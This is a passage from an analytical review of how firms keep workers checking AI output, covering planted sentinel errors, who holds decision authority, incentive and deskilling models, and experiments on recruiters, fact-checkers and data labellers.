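Screeners might learn to look for such flaws instead of for weapons, and Riz à Porta and colleagues warn that this would be a security problem. They measured how realistic the images looked, but not whether screeners use the flaws or whether those who find more false threats also find more real ones. Airports can hardly test the latter on real passengers because real threats are so rare. A firm that uses AI can test it more easily by having someone recheck a sample of finished work and comparing how often its staff caught real and planted errors. At an AI error rate of 1%, though, a sample of 1,000 tasks contains only about ten real errors.

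Researchers have used the false threats to study how attention changes over time. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from a Swiss research centre on aviation security, describes a study of airport screeners. When the workload was high, their detection rate began to fall after ten minutes, and it fell faster as the shift went on. EU rules limit screening to 20 minutes at a stretch, although according to the thesis *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, researchers know little about how performance changes over time. A firm that plants errors in AI output could use them to find out how long its staff can check that output before they tire.

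Judging individuals takes much more data. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends combining results over many images and using a large, representative library of threats. In office work, if one task in twenty is a sentinel and each task takes ten minutes, an analyst needs about four weeks to complete 50 sentinels. If she corrects 40 of them, her true correction rate could still plausibly be anywhere from about 69% to 91%.

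### What planting errors costs

The firm can tell workers about the scheme. In the model, the worker knows how many sentinels to expect, and the bonus can motivate her only if she knows about it. But the firm still shows her answers it knows are wrong, and some people will resent that. Yin and colleagues ask firms that adopt the scheme to pay fairly, be open about their policies and respect workers' autonomy. Checco and colleagues regard hidden tests as part of an exploitative relationship and want platforms to base quality control on trust instead.

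Planted errors may also lead the worker to underestimate the AI. If 6% of the answers she sees are wrong, she has to remember that most of those errors were planted. Otherwise she may do by hand some tasks she should have delegated, as workers in Huang and colleagues' model do when they underestimate the AI.

Sentinels take time as well. If one task in twenty is a sentinel, someone has to do about 105 tasks to produce 100 useful outputs. At ten minutes per task, the extra work takes nearly an hour. That is tolerable for short tasks, but at the same rate an analyst who writes 50 long reports a year would write two or three that nobody needs. The firm would do better to plant a wrong figure in a real report, but then it has to make sure someone removes the figure afterward.

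The scheme can do more harm than good if nobody removes the planted errors that workers miss. With an AI that is wrong 1% of the time and a worker who finds 80% of errors, real errors survive in 0.19% of all tasks and planted ones in 1%. The firm would send out more errors than if it had planted none and nobody had checked. A labelling firm can avoid this by throwing away the items with planted errors, and an airport has nothing to remove because the false gun was never in the bag. A hospital that planted a wrong dose in a draft note would have to hold back every note until it had confirmed that the dose was right. If a nurse could act on the note as soon as the doctor signed it, the hospital should not plant the error.

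## How firms change tools, authority and jobs

Sentinel tasks change how a firm pays a worker without changing the job. But many firms can't plant errors safely, and paying for accuracy may cost them more than careful work is worth. These firms can instead change the AI system, change who makes the final decision, or redesign the job so that it no longer needs careful work.

### Who should have the last word?

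*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) models a firm that must give the final decision to either a person or an AI system. One of its cases is hiring. In an example with invented numbers, the firm's favourite candidate is worth 10 to the firm and 0.45 to the hiring manager, while the manager's favourite is worth 8 to the firm and 0.9 to the manager. Some other candidates are so bad that hiring nobody is better than picking blindly.

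The manager reads applications with effort *e*, between 0 and 1. He learns about the candidates with probability *e*, and the effort lowers his payoff by e²/2. The AI identifies the firm's preferred candidate with probability *E* and otherwise returns nothing. It never recommends the wrong person, so nobody has to check it.

If the manager has the last word, he hires his own favourite when he knows who that is, and otherwise takes the AI's suggestion. If the AI has the last word, the firm turns to the manager only when the AI finds nobody. He has to choose his effort before he learns what the AI found, and his best choice is

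e = 0.9 − 0.45 × E, if he has the last word

e = 0.9 × (1 − E), if the AI has it

Both fall as the AI improves, but the second falls twice as fast, because the AI's success then makes his own work useless.

| How often the AI finds the firm's favourite | Manager's effort if he decides | Firm's payoff if he decides | Manager's effort if the AI decides | Firm's payoff if the AI decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
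| No AI | 0.90 | 7.20 | – | – |
| 30% | 0.77 | 6.83 | 0.63 | 6.53 |
| 60% | 0.63 | 7.26 | 0.36 | 7.15 |
| 90% | 0.50 | 8.51 | 0.09 | 9.07 |

An AI that succeeds 30% of the time leaves this firm worse off than having none. The firm should do without AI until the success rate reaches about 58%, then use it to advise the manager, and let it overrule him from about 67%. (These figures come from the paper's payoff formulas. The paper also offers a shortcut for choosing between the two arrangements, but it turns a ratio of efforts upside down and would give the AI the last word in every row.)

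The firm may gain from an AI whose suggestions the manager dislikes. Suppose the 30% AI suggests someone who is worth 8 to the firm and nothing to the manager. He then has no reason to rely on it, so his effort returns to 0.9 and the firm's payoff rises to 7.44. Athey and colleagues call this antagonistic AI. Stanford HAI's *When the Best AI Isn't Necessarily the Best AI* (2020) describes how this could backfire in hiring. If an unbiased AI keeps suggesting people unlike the manager, a manager who prefers people like himself may read every application to make a case for them instead.

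These results hold only if the manager works hard without AI and much less hard with it. If he cared a third less about whom the firm hires, he would learn about the candidates only 60% of the time on his own. Every improvement in the AI would then help the firm, whoever made the final decision.

It matters as much when the manager learns of the AI's failures. Suppose he hears, before he starts reading, which vacancies the AI failed to fill, and works only on those. He then makes an effort of 0.9 on each, and the firm gets 8.04 with the 30% AI, more than it gets without AI. So the firm doesn't need a worse AI if the manager can see the AI's failures in advance. It has a harder problem when a wrong answer looks like a right one, as in the market report.

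There is some evidence that effort responds in this way. Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, found that recruiters with a lower-quality AI worked harder and judged applicants more accurately (the next section covers such experiments). *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* reports a fact-checking experiment in which people made less effort when they saw confident AI predictions. The best policy there was to automate the cases in which the AI was confident. This is closer to dividing the cases between people and the AI than to choosing a worse AI. There is less direct evidence on who should have authority. *From Automation to Augmentation* (2026) counted only nine pieces of such evidence in the literature it reviewed.

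### Holding back the AI

Athey and colleagues leave pay out of their model. Bastani and Cachon's contracting paradox gives a firm another reason to prefer a less reliable AI, because people who work with it are cheaper to motivate.

The simple example of pay for accuracy shows how this can happen. Suppose an error costs the firm 100. When the AI is wrong 20% of the time, a reward of 5 per correct output is enough to make the worker check fully. Every output is then right, and the firm pays 5 per task. When the AI is wrong 10% of the time, full checking would cost the firm 10 per task. The firm does best to pay for half as much checking, which brings its total cost from pay and remaining errors to 9.75 per task. That total falls back to 5 only when the AI's error rate drops to 5%, at which point the firm pays for no checking. The example leaves out the cost of repairs, which would be higher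 with the worse AI.

A firm might well delay an upgrade, though few would deliberately buy a worse system. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* suggests that the paradox helps explain why many AI projects stall after early success, but it offers no data on this. It advises firms to have people decide when to trust the AI instead of checking everything, which works only if people can tell when the AI is reliable.

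AI can also weaken the incentives of colleagues who never use it. *Artificial Intelligence in Team Dynamics* (Cheng, Dogan and Yildirim, 2025) models a team in which each worker sees whether the previous one did his task, and the firm pays bonuses only if the project succeeds. If the first worker shirks, the second sees this and shirks too, and then so does the third. The first worker expects this, so he does his task. But if an AI takes the second worker's place, it does its task whatever the first worker did. The third worker then can't tell whether the first shirked, so the first has less reason to work.

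Suppose the project succeeds with probability 0.8 if all three tasks get done, 0.4 if two do, 0.2 if one does and 0.1 if none do, and effort costs each worker 1. If a person does the middle task, the first worker's shirking lowers the chance of success from 0.8 to 0.1, so a bonus of 1/0.7 = 1.43 is enough to make him work. If an AI does the middle task, his shirking lowers the chance only to 0.4, so he needs a bonus of 1/0.4 = 2.5.

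Cheng and colleagues find that in a team of three, the firm never replaces the middle worker with AI and may leave some of its AI capacity unused. The firm would even choose an AI that sometimes fails to do its task, if it could. These results depend on workers being able to see each other's effort. If a second analyst can't tell whether the first one checked the figures, for example, there is no peer monitoring for AI to disrupt.

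### When the firm gives up on careful work

A firm can also stop asking for careful work. Fahn, Li and Sun (2026), in *Toward a Bad Job Economy*, assume that AI makes adequate work much easier and careful work only slightly easier. For example, an analyst can get a passable report on electric vans within minutes, but tracing its figures to their sources may take almost as long as before.

The worker in their model chooses between high and low effort. High effort always produces good output, and low effort produces it with probability *r*. (In Huang and colleagues' model, *r* was the chance that a second attempt succeeds.) The firm sees only the output and can't fine the worker, so it pays a wage *w* for good output and nothing for bad. Her payoffs are

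high effort: w − cost of high effort

low effort: r × w − cost of low effort

She chooses high effort if the first is at least as large as the second, which requires

w ≥ (cost of high effort − cost of low effort)/(1 − r)

The wage must also cover the worker's cost of high effort plus her outside option. If the firm settles for low effort, it doesn't need to offer incentives and pays a fixed wage that covers her cost of low effort plus her outside option.

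The denominator, 1 − r, is the chance that low effort shows in the output. It plays the same role as the AI error rate in incentive collapse. Fahn and colleagues hold the denominator fixed and let AI change the numerator, the gap between the two effort costs.

Suppose good output is worth 16, r is 0.8 and the outside option is 0. These numbers and the effort costs below are illustrative.

| | Before AI | With AI |
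|---|---|---|
| Cost of high effort | 3 | 2.8 |
| Cost of low effort | 2 | 1.2 |
| Wage needed for high effort | 1/0.2 = 5 | 1.6/0.2 = 8 |
| Firm's profit with high effort | 11 | 8 |
| Firm's profit with low effort | 10.8 | 11.6 |
| Effort the firm chooses | High | Low |
| Worker's payoff | 2 | 0 |
| Total surplus | 13 | 11.6 |

AI makes both kinds of work easier, yet total surplus falls by 1.4 because the firm gains 0.6 by dropping careful work and the worker loses her rent of 2. If the firm could observe effort, it would pay her 2.8 for careful work and earn 13.2, so AI would raise total surplus.

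Fahn and colleagues call the high-effort job a good job and the low-effort job a bad job, though the tasks can be the same in both. An analyst in the good job uses her judgement and answers for the quality of her report, while one in the bad job follows a procedure and delivers something passable. Fahn and colleagues compare this to the sociologist Harry Braverman's 1974 argument that firms simplify jobs to depend less on their workers' skill. In their account, though, the firm simplifies the job because careful work has become too expensive to motivate.

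### Better outside options can save the good job

A better outside option always raises the wage for low effort, but it raises the wage for careful work only once the outside option is high enough. In the example with AI, the firm has to pay 8 for careful work anyway, so an outside option of up to 5.2 doesn't raise that wage and makes only the bad job more expensive.

| Outside option | Firm's profit before AI | Worker's payoff before AI | Effort the firm chooses with AI | Firm's profit with AI | Worker's payoff with AI |
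|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 2 | Low | 11.6 | 0 |
| 1 | 11 | 2 | Low | 10.6 | 1 |
| 3 | 10 | 3 | Low | 8.6 | 3 |
| 4 | 9 | 4 | High | 8 | 5.2 |
| 6 | 7 | 6 | High | 7.2 | 6 |

When the worker's outside option is between 0.6 and 2, AI leaves both the worker and the firm worse off. Between 2 and 3.6, only the firm loses, because the worker had no rent to lose. Above 3.6, the firm keeps the good job, and the worker may gain from AI because the firm has to raise her wage to keep her careful.

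Raising the worker's outside option from 3 to 4 lowers the firm's profit but increases the total surplus from 11.6 to 13.2. Fahn and colleagues therefore argue that unemployment benefits and other measures that strengthen outside options can make the economy more efficient as well as help workers.

The outside option also depends on what other firms do. In a second version of the model, workers search for jobs and firms decide how many vacancies to post. If AI lowers the profit from good jobs, firms post fewer vacancies, which makes being unemployed worse for workers and pushes more firms towards bad jobs. In some cases total employment falls too. The search model can have two stable outcomes under the same conditions, one with good jobs and one with bad jobs. The paper assumes the economy starts in the good one whenever that outcome is possible, so it may understate how many bad jobs there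 were before AI.

### AI that the firm can't see

Fahn and colleagues argue that a firm may end up using AI even if it lowers profits, because workers may adopt it without asking. A firm can't easily tell whether an analyst drafted a report with a chatbot on her own phone, and surveys suggest that such use is common (a later section gives figures).

In the row with an outside option of 1, the firm pays a wage of 5 before AI, the worker is careful, and her payoff is 2. If she secretly uses AI at that wage, careful work gives her 5 − 2.8 = 2.2 and low effort gives her 0.8 × 5 − 1.2 = 2.8. She therefore uses AI and chooses low effort, and the firm's profit falls from 11 to 0.8 × (16 − 5) = 8.8. Once the firm expects this, it offers the bad job instead. Its profit recovers to 10.6, and her payoff falls to 1. Both would be better off without AI, but the firm couldn't rely on a promise not to use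 it because it couldn't check whether she kept it.

If the firm controls the software, it won't adopt AI in that row, but it will when the outside option is 0, because its profit then rises by 0.6. The worker loses 2, so she has good reason to resist, and in Germany, for example, works councils have a say over workplace technology. The firm can't profitably buy her consent, because her loss exceeds its gain.

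### Does AI really favour adequate work?

Whether the firm switches to the bad job depends on how much AI cuts the cost of high effort compared with low effort. Suppose a tool instead cuts the cost of high effort from 3 to 2.2 and the cost of low effort from 2 to 1.6. The wage needed for careful work falls from 5 to 3, the firm's profit rises to 13, and the worker stays in the good job. A tool that helps her trace figures might have this effect, but one that only writes drafts probably wouldn't.

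But a firm can come to prefer the bad job even if AI saves the same amount on careful and adequate work. If both costs fall by 0.8, the wage for careful work stays at 5 and the worker keeps the whole saving. In the bad job the firm keeps the saving, so its profit there rises from 10.8 to 11.6, above the 11 it still earns from careful work. The good job stays more profitable for the firm only if AI saves noticeably more on careful work than on adequate work, or very little on either.

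Fahn and colleagues support their assumption by citing studies in which AI speeds up the early stages of work and helps weaker workers most. The first finding fits the assumption fairly well. The second is weaker support, because the model is about how much harder it is for one person to be careful than adequate, and comparing weak and strong workers doesn't measure that. The paper also predicts that firms will cut incentive pay for workers with poor outside options, even if their tasks look unchanged, and that pay differences within a job will narrow. It doesn't test either prediction.

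The model also gives the firm no way to improve its information. Suppose the firm finds a measure that careful work always passes and low effort passes only 60% of the time. With AI, the wage for careful work then falls from 8 to 1.6/0.4 = 4, and the firm's profit from careful work rises to 12, above the 11.6 from low effort. In *Pricing Consulting Services in the Age of Agentic AI*, Brynjolfsson and Petropoulos (2026) argue that consultants' internal use of AI will probably at first widen the gap between what consultants know and what their clients know, but that AI may later make outcomes easier to measure. If it does, some of the good jobs that firms drop now could become worth offering again.

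### Less effort now, less skill later

So far, a worker who stops being careful could start again tomorrow. Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong (2026), in *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes*, consider workers who lose skill when they make less effort. In their model, skill, effort and AI assistance add up to a single input, and each extra unit of input raises output by less than the one before:

output = f(skill + effort + AI assistance)

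Each unit of effort is equally burdensome to the worker, so she works until another unit would no longer be worth it. As long as she still makes some effort, each additional unit of AI assistance reduces her effort by one unit and leaves her output unchanged.

To see how this can lower output, suppose, again with invented numbers, that f(x) = 200x/(x + 10) and effort costs 5 per unit, so a worker adds effort only until total input reaches 10. A novice has a skill of 0 and an expert has a skill of 20, so only novices make any effort. Novices become experts at a yearly rate of 0.02 plus 0.02 per unit of effort, and experts become novices again at a yearly rate of 0.1. The table shows where the workforce ends up in the long run.

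| AI assistance | Novice's effort | Share of experts | Average output | Average output minus effort cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 69% | 123 | 107 |
| 5 | 5 | 55% | 123 | 112 |
| 10 | 0 | 17% | 108 | 108 |
| 20 | 0 | 17% | 138 | 138 |

As assistance rises from 5 to 10 units, experts produce more and novices produce the same, but average output falls because far fewer people become experts. Beyond 10 units, novices have no effort left to cut, so further assistance raises average output, which returns to its original level at about 14 units.

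The last column shows that the damage is smaller than the drop in output suggests. With 10 units of assistance, output is 12% lower than without AI, but workers save so much effort that the net result is slightly higher. The real loss is the fall from 112 to 108, which happens because workers ignore how today's effort affects their future skill. An employer could avoid part of this loss by paying people to practise, although some of them would take their skill to other employers.

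These results depend on skill growing with effort and fading without it. If skill grew at the same rate whatever people did, or never faded, more assistance could only help. Aouad and colleagues cite a randomised trial by Shen and Tamkin in which software developers learned an unfamiliar programming library with or without AI. Those with AI weren't significantly more productive, and scored 17% lower on a later test on the library. Developers who asked the AI conceptual questions or adapted its suggestions by hand kept more of the benefit of learning. The trial supports the assumption that people learn less when they do less, but it can't show how fast an experienced worker forgets, which heavily influences the size of the effect in the table.

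### When more capable AI lowers output

Aouad and colleagues also find that a more capable AI can lower output without the worker losing any skill, if she has to choose her effort before she knows whether the AI has failed. For example, a programmer may decide how thoroughly to review AI code before she knows whether it contains errors.

Suppose a report needs ten hours of input and is worth 100, and each missing hour lowers its value by 10. The analyst values each hour she avoids working at 2. The AI replaces all ten hours with probability 0.9 and otherwise contributes nothing. If she skips an hour, she saves 2 and loses 10 × 0.1 = 1 on average, so she skips all ten. Average output falls from 100 without AI to 90. With a less capable AI that replaces only five hours, with the same probability, it would fall only to 95. If the first AI worked only 75% of the time, she would lose 2.5 on average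 by skipping an hour, so she would work all ten and output would stay at 100.

This case resembles that of the hiring manager who works harder with a worse AI, but here the drop in output leaves nobody worse off. The analyst, who receives the full value of the report, gives up 10 of that value to save 20 in effort. The drop is a problem only if errors harm someone else, as they would the consulting firm's client.

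The result depends on how output responds to effort. In this example, each hour contributes fully until the report is complete, and further hours add nothing. More generally, the result requires the value of extra input to fall at an increasing rate. If output rises with the logarithm of input, a more capable AI always raises output. The result also disappears if the worker can see whether the AI has failed before she decides how much work to do.

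Most workers are somewhere in between, since they can look at the AI's output but can't always tell whether it is good. Suppose the analyst's first impression of a draft is right 65% of the time. If she redid every draft that looked bad, she would redo 38% of them. Averaged over all drafts, this would take 7.6 in effort and add only 6.5 in value, so she is better off ignoring her doubts. If her first impression were right 75% of the time, she would redo 30% of the drafts, which would take 6 in effort and add 7.5 in value, so she would act on her doubts.

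The second analyst therefore keeps practising on nearly a third of her reports, and the first stops practising altogether. If practice also improves people's judgement of AI output, the gap between their skills widens, and Aouad and colleagues show that a workforce can split into a skilled group and an unskilled one. Their model predicts this split only if more skilled workers judge AI output better. They cite a study by Allen and Choudhury in which workers with more experience in a field judged an algorithm's output more accurately.

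Aouad and colleagues recommend training people to evaluate AI output and designing tools that require some effort from users first, for instance by asking them clarifying questions before giving an answer. In the example, training that raised the first analyst's accuracy from 65% to 75% would be enough for her to act on her doubts. Clarifying questions would keep her thinking about the task, but she would still have to decide whether to believe the draft.

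## Experiments on whether people check less when AI is better

The models discussed so far predict that people check less as AI improves. Experiments partly support this, but people may check less for at least four reasons, and each calls for a different response from the firm.

### Four explanations of weak checking

Suppose the analyst's AI system improves and its error rate falls from 20% of tasks to 10%, but the share of its errors that she finds falls from 80% to 40%. The share of outputs still wrong after her check then rises from 4% to 6%. The table gives four possible explanations, using the example in which an effort of *e* finds a share *e* of the errors and costs e²/2.

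| Explanation | Why she finds only 40% of the errors | What would bring her back to 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Unrewarded effort | A correct output is worth 4 to her, but an error costs the firm 8 | A reward of 8 |
| Limited attention | She looks as hard as before, but overlooks more errors because she meets them less often | More errors to find, such as planted ones |
| Mistaken beliefs | A correct output is worth 8 to her, but she thinks the AI is wrong only 5% of the time | Learning the true error rate |
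| Sensible saving | An error costs only 4 in all, and she bears that cost herself | A higher reward, but it would be a waste |

In the last row she is right to check less, even though more of her output is wrong than with the old system, because preventing more errors would not be worth the extra effort to her.

Researchers who record only effort and accuracy therefore can't tell these explanations apart. Unrewarded effort and sensible saving are the same decision for the worker, who in both cases weighs the effort of checking against what she earns from it. They differ only in whether someone else loses more from an error than she does, as the institution does when workers over-delegate in Huang and colleagues' model. To separate the other explanations, researchers have to change the reward, the frequency of errors or people's beliefs about the AI while keeping everything else the same.

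### Recruiters with better and worse AI

The most direct test, and one of the oldest, is an experiment Dell'Acqua reported in 2022. He hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 job applications each and pick the candidates who were good at maths. He built the applications from an international test of adult skills, so he knew how good each candidate was. One group of recruiters worked without AI. The others saw AI recommendations that were right about 75%, about 85% or more than 99% of the time, and he told them how accurate theirs were. He paid all the recruiters their usual hourly rate, $40.25 on average, plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

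The recruiters got feedback on the first 12 applications so that they could get used to the AI. The results come from the other 32. Dell'Acqua measured effort by how long the recruiters spent on each application and how often they clicked to open parts of it. In the table, the figure for each group with AI is the average for the group without AI plus the effect he estimated.

| | No AI | AI right 75% of the time | AI right 85% of the time | AI right over 99% of the time |
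|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per application | 20.2 | 30.2 | 18.8 | 18.8 |
| Clicks per application | 8.1 | 8.7 | 8.2 | 8.1 |
| Recommendations followed | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Correct decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |

Recruiters with the 85% AI spent 38% less time than those with the 75% AI, a statistically significant difference, but about as much time as those with no AI. The worse AI made people work longer than they would have alone. This is hard to reconcile with models in which AI replaces effort, including Dell'Acqua's own, because they predict that people work hardest when the AI provides no information. Perhaps the recruiters spent the extra ten seconds deciding whether to overrule advice they didn't trust. They don't seem to have gathered much more information, since the number of clicks did not differ significantly between groups. Clicks alone would therefore have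 shown no significant effect of AI quality on effort.

The evidence on accuracy is weaker than the experiment's reputation suggests. The two middle groups differ by one percentage point in correct decisions, which could easily be chance (p = 0.52). On a ten-point scale that also counts the recruiters' confidence, those with the worse AI scored 0.2 points higher, a difference of borderline statistical significance. Ethan Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence*, as quoted in Jason Collins's blog post *Human-AI Collaboration* (2024), says that recruiters with high-quality AI made worse decisions than recruiters with no AI. But in Dell'Acqua's results they did slightly better, though this difference could also be chance.

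It is also hard to call these recruiters lazy. Those with the 85% accurate AI were right 74% of the time, but would have been right about 85% of the time if they had accepted every recommendation. They overruled the AI too often, or in the wrong cases.

The recruiters with the better AI may well have been sensible to spend less time. Over 32 applications, those with the worse AI spent about six more minutes, worth $4 at the average hourly rate, and made a third of one more correct decision on average. That comes to about $13 for each additional correct decision, if the difference is real. A firm hiring software engineers might be willing to pay that to avoid a mistake, but if the bonus rose in proportion to accuracy, the extra percentage point earned a recruiter only 20 cents. So the recruiters may have saved time sensibly, or they may have been paid too little for effort the firm would have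 valued, depending on what a bad decision costs the firm. Limited attention is an unlikely explanation, because the AI's errors were not rare in either group. Mistaken beliefs about the AI are also unlikely, because the recruiters knew its accuracy and had practised with it.

### Fact-checkers who could see the AI's confidence

In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky tested a much larger group on a shorter task. In July 2024 they asked 1,501 American adults to judge whether 30 statements based on Wikipedia were true. Participants saw each statement with a link to a Google search on its subject and an estimate from OpenAI's GPT-4o of the probability that it was true. The researchers had adjusted these estimates so that, for example, about 70% of the statements marked 70% were true. Participants earned 35 cents for each correct answer, and more accurate answers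 also raised their chance of winning another $20.

The researchers measured effort by time spent, clicks on the search link, and whether people said they had used an outside source. People spent about 40% less time when the AI's answer was certain than when it gave even odds. This difference overstates the AI's influence, because statements that get confident answers from GPT-4o also tend to be a little easier for people.

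A second round, in September 2024, avoids this problem by randomizing which statements participants judged with the AI's probability shown and which they judged without it. It had about 2,000 new participants.

| | Without the AI's probability | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds per statement | 48.3 | 44.6 |
| Clicked the search link | 41.8% | 37.2% |
| Reported using an outside source | 69.4% | 63.0% |

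Effort was thus 8% to 11% lower with AI. People spent 7 seconds less on statements that the AI rated more than 75% likely to be true, but only 1 second less, which could be chance, on those it rated 25% to 75% likely. They cut back mainly where their own research was least likely to change the answer, as we would expect if they were saving effort sensibly, but not if they were inattentive.

How much did this cost them? A participant's final answer combines what she found out with what the AI told her, so her accuracy alone can't show whether she found out less. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky estimated this in three steps:

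1. They took the answers people gave without AI, which reflect only their own information, and worked out how reliable each answer was. If only 60% of the statements that people called 80% likely turned out to be true, an answer of 80% counted as 60%.
2. They estimated how the quality of this information varied with the three measures of effort on similar statements.
3. They took the effort people made with the AI in view and calculated how good their own information must have been.

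By this estimate, seeing the AI's probability lowered the chance that a person's own information pointed to the right answer by only 0.1 percentage points, which is not statistically different from zero. The drop was 2.7 points for the fairly rare statements that the AI rated as probably false. The method assumes that a minute of searching is equally informative whether or not people have seen the AI's answer. If people only skim the search results after seeing a confident answer, the true drop is larger than estimated.

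The worse mistake was to check and then trust the result of the check too much. When GPT-4o put the probability above 69% or below 33%, participants would have been right more often if they had accepted its judgement. In the second round, the researchers let the AI decide these cases and gave people only the rest. Accuracy rose from 72.3% to 74.9%, while the time people spent fell from 44.6 to 20 seconds per statement.

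The cause was participants' overconfidence in their own judgment, not a mistaken belief about the AI. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* estimates that participants would have gained 1.7 percentage points in accuracy if they had judged their own information correctly, but only 0.1 points if they had given the AI's probability the right weight. The paper contrasts them with the radiologists in the X-ray experiment described earlier, who distrusted the AI but weren't overconfident. It suggests that professionals know their own abilities better and are more wary of outside advice, but this is a guess, since the two experiments also differ in almost everything else.

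Because GPT-4o is now an old model, the researchers also calculated what would happen with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026. With web access, it classified 86.4% of a sample of 5,000 statements correctly. If people made every final decision and responded to its probabilities as they had to GPT-4o's, accuracy would fall to 83.0%. The best division of labour would leave people 13.9% of the statements, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o, and raise accuracy only to 86.7%. Nobody has tested these calculations with real participants. The model's true error rate may also be lower than these figures suggest. Of 20 apparent errors the researchers checked, 12 came from wrong or ambiguous answers in the database, which suggests that the model was wrong on about 5% of statements.

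### Do people check the answers that are wrong?

These fact-checkers could tell which statements needed less effort because they had a reliable probability for each one. Someone who reads a chatbot's answer usually has only the text, which may be worded just as confidently when it is wrong.

*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants made decisions with the help of a language model and could follow links or search the web to check its answers. When the display showed no uncertainty, they did not check wrong answers significantly more often than correct ones. When it showed how uncertain the answer as a whole was, 51% reported an internet search after a wrong answer and 40% after a correct one. When it showed the uncertainty of particular relations stated in the answer, they clicked links on 20% of wrong answers and 12% of correct ones, and web searches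 roughly doubled. Marking uncertainty word by word made no significant difference.

So people will direct their checking if they have some sign of where the errors are likely to be. Without one, a person who wants to save effort can only check everything less, and will miss errors she would have wanted to find. None of the four explanations covers this difficulty. The question-answering experts described earlier also faced it when they disagreed with the AI.

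Even then, people may look at an answer and accept it anyway. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examines 122 questions on which an AI model had low confidence, the kind a firm would want to pass to a person. The model was wrong on 76 of them. People who saw its answers did much better on the questions it had right but no better on those it had wrong, where they adopted the wrong answer more than half the time. Errors were common among these questions, so limited attention is a poor explanation.

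In other experiments, researchers deliberately had the AI give wrong answers. Slashdot's *'Cognitive Surrender' Leads AI Users To Abandon Logical Thinking, Research Finds* summarises one in which a chatbot was wrong half the time. People who scored high on a test of fluid intelligence consulted it less and overruled its mistakes more often, while those who regarded AI as an authority were more easily misled. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* describes another, in which access to AI advice cut the share of people who answered "I don't know" from 44% to 3%. Accuracy fell from 27% to 9%, and confidence rose from 30% to 76%.

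Much of this alarming effect comes from the design of the experiments. Suppose someone accepts every answer from a system that is wrong 2% of the time. She makes few mistakes and saves a lot of work. If a researcher then gives her a system that is wrong half the time and doesn't tell her, the same habit looks foolish because the researcher has made her belief about the AI false. The experiment can show how quickly she notices the change, but not whether she checks too little at work. The first study similarly notes that "cognitive surrender is not inherently irrational", and that as people rely more on AI, their results depend more on how good it is.

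These experiments also give a different picture of motivation from at least one account of workplaces. According to The Next Web, paying people for correct answers barely helped, which counts against unrewarded effort. But Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) reports a paper from March 2026 in which the main reason service workers didn't validate AI-generated content was that nobody was paying attention to the errors. Both can be true. Money won't help someone who is already sure that a wrong answer is right, but it may well help someone who suspects a mistake and has no reason to look for it. (The next section covers experiments that change pay or accountability.)

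### What people conclude from an AI's mistakes

If mistaken beliefs explain weak checking, it matters how people form them. Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, tested whether people judge an AI system as they would judge a person. Someone who can solve a hard equation can nearly always add, so we take success on a hard task as a sign of general ability and failure on an easy one as a sign of incompetence. These inferences can be wrong for AI. On 414 school maths problems, ChatGPT 3.5 was right 82% of the time and the average person 67%, but the problems that people found hard were no harder for the AI.

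In the first experiment, 911 participants predicted whether ChatGPT would solve a problem, and another 222 predicted whether a randomly chosen person would. They then saw how ChatGPT or the person had done on a different problem, and could revise their predictions. Participants expected ChatGPT to do worse on problems that are hard for people, although the effect was about half as strong as in predictions about a person. They also lost more confidence in ChatGPT after it failed an easy problem than after it failed a hard one.

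Experience didn't fix this. In a second experiment, 117 participants assigned 60 problems, one by one, to either a human or an AI, and saw each time whether their choice had been right. Humans solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of each, so the best policy was to give the AI only the hard problems. When the AI had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot, 34% of participants ended up giving it every problem. When it appeared as a plain black box, 15% did.

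An analyst who reasons this way would be most at risk of skipping a necessary check after the AI has done something impressive. If it builds a sophisticated forecast, she may see no need to check whether it copied the van registrations correctly. But this is an inference from Dreyfuss and Raux's results, because they measured predictions and choices, not checking.

They also ran a field experiment with 905 current or expecting parents and a chatbot that gives parenting advice. Everyone saw useless answers that the chatbot had really given. Half saw mistakes a person might make, such as explaining where to install a car seat when asked which brand to buy, and the other half saw stranger ones. Afterward, 39% of those who saw the stranger mistakes chose to receive a link to the chatbot, compared with 49% of those who saw the understandable ones. The same way of thinking made people trust a mostly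 accurate system too little.

A newer experiment doesn't find this pattern. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) had 577 people work with an AI that generates diagrams, and planted errors in 10%, 30% or 50% of the diagrams. The errors were in easy diagrams for some participants and in hard ones for others. The researchers then used bids to measure people's willingness to use the AI. More errors lowered it, as expected. They had also predicted, before collecting the data, that errors on easy diagrams would lower it further because such errors are more surprising, but they found no significant difference.

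The two studies conflict less than they seem to. In the first maths experiment, participants revised their predictions after seeing a single result, so they had little evidence besides the difficulty of the problem. In the diagram experiment, some participants saw as many as five errors and could count them. But the maths participants who saw 60 results still made the mistake, so being able to count errors can't fully explain the difference. People may also find it easier to see why an AI would fail at a diagram than at a sum. Both studies support the idea that people adjust their use of AI to the mistakes they happen to see, and they may see none if the system is very accurate.

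### When errors are rare

In laboratory search tasks, people looking for a target, such as a particular shape among many others, miss a larger share of targets when these are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), citing work on the effect by Wolfe and colleagues and by Horowitz, finds it among people who label data used to train AI. The researchers varied the share of items containing a target from 10% to 90%. When targets were rarer, people missed them more often and raised false alarms less often. In one of two versions of the study, people missed more than half of the targets when 10% of items contained one.

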